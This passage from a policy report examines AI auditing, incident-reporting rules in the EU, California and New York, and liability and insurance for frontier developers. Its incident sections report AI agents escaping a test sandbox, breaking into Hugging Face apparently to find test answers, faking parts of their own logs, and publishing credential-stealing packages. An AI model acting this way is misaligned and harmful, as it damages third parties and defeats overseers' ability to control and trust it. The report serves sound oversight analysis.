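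Outsiders who work beside a company's staff every day may also adopt the staff's view of what is normal, or hope to be hired by the company. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they take a job at a bank they supervised. Anthropic and OpenAI could write a similar rule into their evaluators' contracts. They could also let evaluators report concerns directly to a public authority without asking the company's permission, so that an authority with enforcement powers could act on what the evaluators see.

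### Too few auditors, no agreed standard

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality, according to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing. This objection is serious because two competent auditors could examine the same framework and reach different conclusions, and a company could hire the more lenient one. The White House accord's promise of an outside auditor has the same weakness.

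The head of the Transparency Coalition replied at the hearing that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could provide the same confidence in AI. The history of accounting partly supports him, because the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to mandatory audits before the profession had detailed standards.

In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Much of this was stock supposedly held in warehouses. The company's auditors had not inspected the stock, and such inspections were not then a standard requirement. The profession made them normal practice the following year. Early AI audits will probably miss things too, so their reports should describe exactly what the auditors checked, as AB 1405 will require.

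The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to, and a strict independence rule would exclude some of the best. Compliance audits need fewer of these specialists than tests of dangerous capabilities. An accounting firm can check dates, approvals and test logs while a small technical team examines the difficult parts. Public evaluation centres could also train people and employ them between audits.

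Developers have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and each additional person with access to the model's weights could leak them. But bank examiners and financial auditors also handle information that could cause great damage if leaked. Illinois could keep its restrictions on copying and let the public see only the redacted report, while requiring developers to give the full version to a few cleared officials.

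## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Incident-reporting laws require a company to tell an authority about an accident within days, whereas an auditor who visits once a year may not hear of it for many months. Frontier developers now have reporting duties in the EU and California, but both sets of rules leave out many events that officials would want to know about, including most close calls.

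### What incident reports are for

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

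The disaster led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. The FAA had first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

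Medical-device law makes some incident reporting compulsory. In the EU, a manufacturer must report an incident that led or "might have led" to death or serious harm, and must also report a significant rise in less serious problems. If a nurse notices an infusion pump doubling a dose and stops it in time, the hospital may treat this as an isolated near miss, but a manufacturer that receives ten such reports from ten hospitals can trace them to a faulty key.

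The risk management plans that chemical companies send the Environmental Protection Agency include a history of accidents that caused deaths, injuries or other significant harm. For each accident, the company states the chemical, the quantity, the cause if known and what it changed afterwards. Sites with more hazardous processes must also investigate near misses that could have led to a catastrophic release, but they don't have to include them in the history.

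The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk AI systems, lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, adds that regulators can't enforce the law against dangers they don't know about. These two purposes can conflict, because a company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason to interpret its reporting duty narrowly.

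### How quickly developers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but doesn't set a deadline in days. The Code sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
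| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
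| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The Code's reporting deadlines resemble those in EU medical device law, which allows 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Under the Code, the period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the state's 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

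California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. A signatory of the Code must describe the harm, the chain of events and its response, as far as it knows them. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of that. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

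### Finding incidents after release

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident has little effect if the developer isn't looking for incidents. The EU therefore requires medical device makers to collect and analyse data on every device throughout its life, a duty called post-market surveillance. The Code similarly requires signatories to check sources such as police reports and news, and to make it easy for users and business customers to report problems. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an approved reference model.

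California sets no standard for how developers look for incidents, although members of the public can also report them to the Office of Emergency Services. LawAI recommends a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that a developer can't avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

Monitoring customers' use would not have caught the best-known incidents of 2026, which began in developers' own test environments.

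### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents running on the models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

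Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. It had stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

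### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- *Weights.* Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophe.* A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- *Loss of control.* A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
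- *Deception.* A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. When Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, METR found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish.

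Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe. The counterargument is that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had ordered, and the same behaviour could do far more damage against a hospital or a power company. Both positions are reasonable, so a developer that prefers not to report can choose the narrower one. LawAI also points out that no public data confirms that the internal model mainly responsible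 was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as SB 53 requires of a frontier model.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Two weeks later, METR published its evidence of faked logs. This problem stems from California's definition, because the law requires no report until someone has established that a model was deceptive, and officials may need an investigation to find that out.

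LawAI would replace these judgments with a list of events that developers can observe. Developers would have to report the theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one was harmed. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. It is reasonable to exclude ordinary security incidents, such as a stolen laptop, but a list limited to what models do would exclude them anyway.

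In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters reported that the recommendations he released in November would widen reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI, which opposed California's first frontier AI bill, has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

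The wording of any new category will matter. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control" in this case because, in her view, the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, with the access it had given them, under a faulty reward. Defining the category as any escape from a test environment, rather than as "loss of control", would avoid repeating this dispute with each incident.

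### What the AI Act counts as serious

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a set purpose, such as recruitment software, and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. LawAI thinks harm to property is the only one of the four outcomes that could plausibly fit the Hugging Face break-in. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report.

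The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, and the Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. A company could argue that only attacks *on* a model count. LawAI replies that the model can also be the attacker, because both texts mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. It also points to signs that this breach was serious, such as the number of agents and their escape from the controls meant to keep them apart.

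This argument is persuasive against OpenAI, which signed the Code. It is weaker against a company that didn't sign, because the Commission's guidelines don't bind a court.

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, the Code gave it until 25 July to report, so a notice before its 21 July announcement met the deadline. The officials expected more information from both companies, so these early notices may have been brief.

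### Whether the Act covers events in testing

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so it matters which models the agents at Hugging Face were running on. OpenAI said the main one, an internal research model, was "not intended for public release". Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, the day of the earliest actions that Hugging Face reconstructed.

There is a straightforward argument that the reporting duty does not cover the break-in. The break-in grew out of an internal test that began before Sol's release, and the model mainly responsible was never going to be sold. Article 2 does bring testing in real-world conditions under the Act, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI never meant its agents to leave the laboratory, so the test does not fit that definition well. A court might also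 hesitate to interpret broadly a duty that can lead to large fines.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model's development before and after release as part of one life cycle, which begins with the main training run. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has described the AI Office's information requests as enforcement of the Act. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

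LawAI suggests that Sol's part in the incident could bring it within the Act. An incident is serious if a model leads to it "directly or indirectly", so a model on the market doesn't have to be the main cause. The report would then have to cover every model that played a significant role, including the internal one. LawAI also mentions some authors' broader view that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement has to wait until launch.

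LawAI's argument works fairly well here, because Sol was already on sale when OpenAI discovered the break-in. If every model involved were internal, the argument wouldn't work, and a developer could have a strong case for not reporting the incident, even if its agents had attacked a European company. LawAI suggests requiring reports on internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, but concedes that the current Act may not support this.

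### Incidents that came to light late

OpenAI's reports to the EU were uneven. Between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to leave results and tips for later agents. Some also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Four outside researchers reconstructed this activity. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

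In another incident in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't file one.

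In the Medicare case in Australia, OpenAI's agents gained access to a government health portal in June, but OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until months later. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 specifically requires a developer to warn the victim of its agents, or the government of a country outside the EU where the harm occurred. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it may not know that anyone has broken in.

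On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations that happened during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. If the Code's five-day reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, the date Anthropic's staff first realised what had happened matters more than the date of the announcement.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An escape like this does little damage, but other developers can learn from it that their own sandboxes may be weak, much as TWA could have learned from the United crew's near miss.

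LawAI argues that the AI Act should cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. The drafting history makes it hard to interpret the Act that way. The Commission's 2021 proposal, like medical device law, covered incidents that "might have led" to harm. Those words are missing from the final Act, and a court could conclude that legislators removed them on purpose.

The Code mentions near misses mainly as information for the developer's own risk assessment. A signatory must also report patterns of near misses connected to a serious incident, but by then the harm has happened. SB 53 has no general duty to report near misses.

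A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than officials can review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports about medical devices each year. If agents tried to get around their controls in 3 of every 10,000 runs, a developer carrying out a million runs a day would have 300 attempts to report daily. The FDA lets manufacturers combine many routine malfunctions in quarterly summaries. AI developers could do the same for attempts that their controls blocked, and send individual reports only when an agent got out of its test environment or reached someone else's system.

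Developers also need some assurance that keeping an honest count of incidents won't be used against them. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public while telling investigators of more than 80. The higher figure was the company's own count, not a count of confirmed attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The state has good reason to ask why the figures differ, but another developer might conclude that it is safer not to keep a count.

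LawAI suggests a safe harbour like aviation's, or at least a promise that the AI Office will treat developers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Aviation's limits on protection would also be worth copying. Protection could cover an escape that harmed nobody, but not a break-in at another company or a failure to fix a weakness the developer had already reported.

### Confidential reports and California's yearly summary

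Incident reports can reveal unfixed weaknesses, so some secrecy is necessary. California exempts the reports from public-records requests. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. LawAI points out that the law doesn't let the two offices alert other developers exposed to the same failure. NASA, by contrast, sends alerts about hazards to the people who can fix them.

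From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain little, since the state concluded that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A report of no incidents could mean that developers had a safe year, that they failed to report incidents, or that what happened fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

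Combining the figures also protects identities less well in AI than in aviation. A table of near misses can cover thousands of pilots without identifying any of them, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which company had the one serious incident. To prevent that, officials would have to remove the details that make the report useful. A better report would describe the type of failure and the remedy in full but omit the company and the date.

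The FDA's experience shows the harm that too much secrecy can do. For years, the agency let some device makers file summaries of malfunctions in a database that doctors couldn't see. It ended the scheme in 2019, after journalists found that more than a million incidents had been reported to the database since 2016.

### The missing investigator

After a serious US air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as well as airlines and manufacturers. It can compel evidence, and the aircraft's recorders preserve much of what it needs. Manufacturers lend it engineers but can't send lawyers to take part. The board can issue recommendations but can't impose fines, and courts can't admit its report in a lawsuit for damages. The US Chemical Safety Board is a similar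 body for chemical accidents.

An aircraft manufacturer can't limit what the safety board investigates, but AI has no equivalent board. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to examine the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI limited their examination to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

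Attorney General Rob Bonta can compel evidence, and he subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it. But because his task is to prove violations, the company and its staff have good reason to answer cautiously. The AI Office can also demand information, but it enforces the law too, and it would struggle to judge impartially whether its own earlier supervision had been adequate.

LawAI recommends that California's Office of Emergency Services have the power to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. It also recommends requiring developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. These powers would fill much of the gap, though the office would be investigating an industry whose reports it also receives and reviews. A separate board would be more independent, but it would probably have to be federal or shared among states, because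 few states could afford enough specialists for a handful of investigations a year.

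## Penalties, liability and money to cover losses

Public authorities can punish developers with fines and orders even when nobody has been harmed, and liability law lets injured people sue for compensation. EU fines are large enough to worry a big developer, but those in the US state AI laws are not. None of these laws requires a developer to show that it could pay for a catastrophe.

### Fines and recall orders

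The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can fine both careless and deliberate breaches. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code.

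| Law | Highest fine | Share of a $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($1.5 billion) |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.002%, then 0.006% |

A company with that turnover takes in $1 million about every ten minutes and $1.5 billion in 11 days. The EU's €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with no revenue. California's penalties don't apply to these companies. Illinois also relies on civil penalties.

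A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a promised three-week delay, and the state has a one-in-four chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so California would need to prove more than 400 violations. The statute doesn't explain how to count them, so a month without promised tests could be one violation or thirty, one for each day.

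The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can negotiate first and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. These orders could cost more than a fine. If the company with the $50 billion turnover earned a fifth of it from one model in the EU, restricting that model for three months would cost it $2.5 billion in sales.

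### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, the Commission had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, according to Bloomberg. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act's rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading makes practical sense, because an escaped model can do the same damage as one on sale. The text of the Act gives it less support, since a developer doesn't place a model on the market by losing control of it. A company could challenge a fine on this ground before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

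US state attorneys general have gone further, mostly by using older laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, and Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Florida has also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without outside oversight.

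California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the company made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

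The California claims described in the newspaper rest on public nuisance and the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, both much older than SB 53. The ban carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but a single case can involve many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. A developer could therefore owe far more under this ban than under SB 53.

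A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that California cities and counties had brought over lead paint. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids because it thought nuisance law didn't fit the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI differs from both because it concerns what the company did in its own tests.

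More cases may follow. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and other developers, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California is also investigating sexual images made with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

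### How a safety framework becomes evidence

Victims can bring their own lawsuits under tort law, the body of law on compensation for wrongful harm. The usual claim is negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

A risk-management duty helps to define reasonable care. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and give considerable weight to a company's failure to follow industry standards. A company usually has to comply with regulation to avoid liability, but it can comply and still be liable. It can't rely on common practice either. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling that a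 tugboat should have had a working radio receiver because one cost little compared with the cargo at risk, even though most tugs didn't have one. They argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already have some legal force.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer whose filters failed in Portuguese could repair them by delaying release, at a cost of $5 million. The repair would cut the chance of a $200 million attack from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is $8 million (4% × $200 million), so releasing the model unrepaired would be careless. If the repair cut the chance only from 2% to 1%, the saving would be $2 million and the company could reasonably go ahead.

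In a real case, lawyers would dispute those percentages, and the developer's own documents would be important evidence. If the developer promised in its framework to run tests in every supported language, that shows it saw the risk and thought the precaution feasible. The victim's lawyer would then have a strong argument if nobody ran the tests. A record of careful tests would help the developer.

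Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines gaps in negligence law, which protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim in negligence. A company that spends millions investigating a break-in by escaped AI agents could also have trouble bringing a claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them.

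He also wants courts to let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. Victims could otherwise struggle to find an expert witness, because many independent evaluators used to work for the developers and depend on them for access to models. Families have already sued over chatbots' alleged role in suicides. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one such case, against Character Technologies, and the parties settled in January 2026. California has barred defendants from claiming as a defense that the AI acted autonomously.

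### Models as products

Under product liability law, a victim may not have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. It is unsettled whether Article 55 of the AI Act counts as such a requirement. If it does, an inadequate risk assessment could help an injured person win a claim.

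Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used only for work. The developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

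American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group published in July 2026, would settle the question in any state that adopted it. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the AI model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't count as a substantial alteration, nor would changes that the developer should have known its release would enable.

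Under the bill, a judge deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's process for identifying and reducing risks, the independence of its tests, and whether people could realistically stop the model in time. The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume they were unfavourable.

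The main uncertainty is whether the bill covers internal use. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability normally requires a company to sell or distribute something, so it excludes harm from stolen weights or an agent that escapes a test. The bill classifies frontier models as products "for all purposes" of a state's product liability law, but a court might still require a sale.

### Strict liability and the polluter-pays principle

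People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must compensate anyone injured as a result, however careful they were. American courts apply this strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI the same way. In his view, negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on others. An AI developer could similarly follow every established precaution and still release a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Strict liability would make the developer weigh the whole risk and consider delaying the release.

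Under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds software flaws brings society $10 billion in benefits and causes $2 billion of harm, and its developer earns $1 billion of the benefits. Releasing the model leaves society $8 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion. Weil answers that customers who value AI should be willing to pay higher prices. Higher prices would let the developer recover more of the benefits to customers, but not the benefits to other people whose bank or hospital becomes more secure. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability partly for this reason.

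The polluter-pays principle in the EU treaties requires polluters to bear the cost of preventing and repairing environmental damage. Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive, operators of listed hazardous activities can be liable for this cost even if they weren't at fault. A public authority can order the clean-up, so a river that nobody owns can be restored without an injured person having to sue. A similar power would be useful for AI harms spread over many people, such as election interference, because these harms rarely give any one person a claim.

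### When a user misuses the model

Misuse makes both approaches harder to apply, because a criminal stands between the developer and the victim. The victim must first show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. If a criminal's chance of success is P₀ without the model and P₁ with it, the probability that the model made the difference in a successful attack is

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

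In the earlier hospital example, AI raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, so two-thirds of the successful attacks would have failed without it. That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If AI raised the rate only to 0.15%, the share would be one-third, and every victim would lose in court, including those who were harmed because of the model. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it removes the need to prove fault but not causation. Many victims would also never learn that the attacker had used AI.

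The second obstacle is that a criminal chose to misuse the model. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' public warnings about misuse and the scenarios the Code requires make it hard to argue that it was. But courts have still protected some makers of dangerous goods, and in 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Courts also rarely apply strict liability for dangerous activities after the dangerous object has left the defendant's control. A developer that publishes its model's weights could therefore escape strict liability more easily than one that keeps its model on its own servers, although publication is harder to reverse.

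A criminal who misuses an AI model resembles the polluter in the polluter-pays principle more closely than the developer does, but often can't pay for the damage. The Environmental Liability Directive lets an operator avoid the cost if a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures. A similar rule for AI would make the developer pay unless it could prove that its safeguards were adequate. Nuclear law supports this approach because, as Kierans and colleagues note, operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties. Such a rule would give a developer a reason to maintain its safeguards without making it liable for every crime committed with its model.

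### Making sure that someone can pay

Even a clear right to compensation is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt. Liability also gives a developer no added reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for, because a company that can pay $10 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Older regimes deal with this in three main ways.

Banks must hold capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the basic international standard, a bank with €100 million in ordinary business loans needs at least €8 million of capital. Banks also pay into deposit-insurance funds, so healthy banks help repay depositors when another bank fails.

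Nuclear law combines compulsory insurance with a shared fund. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about further losses. Japanese law required about ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima site, but compensation for the disaster there has exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the operator needed government support to pay it.

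A nuclear-style fund would be harder to build for AI because there are so few developers. If each of five developers owed the same $166 million, the fund and the first layer of insurance would total only $1.3 billion. Reaching $16 billion would take about $3.1 billion from each. The largest companies could afford that, but a smaller one might not. Weil rejects the nuclear model's liability cap because that model mainly serves to compensate victims, while he wants developers to treat every additional dollar of expected harm as a cost.

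The AI Act and the three state laws don't require developers to hold capital for catastrophic losses, buy insurance or contribute to a compensation fund. Insurers haven't made up for this. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Specialist insurers sell policies for narrower problems, such as losses when an AI tool performs worse than promised. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe.

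Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, because one flaw in a popular model could cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day. House fires are easier to price because they are common and mostly independent. Making insurance compulsory now might stop smaller developers from operating, or lead to policies that exclude the worst risks. A more realistic law would require developers to buy a modest amount of cover and finance a public fund for losses above that amount.

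### Whether liability discourages investigation

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues presented tort law as a useful supplement to regulation. Courts can judge a new practice without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and courts across many states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. The prospect of damages also raises the cost of breaking a safety rule, which would help in California, where the fines are small. They admitted that lawsuits take years and that most end in settlements, which create no precedent.

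Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, had become more pessimistic by June 2026. He still thinks negligence is the best foundation for tort claims, but he argues that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the harm they may be causing. A test that reveals a danger can become the victim's best evidence. Other industries have the same problem, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own technology, because they have most of the expertise and all of the newest models. He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks to earn enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose.

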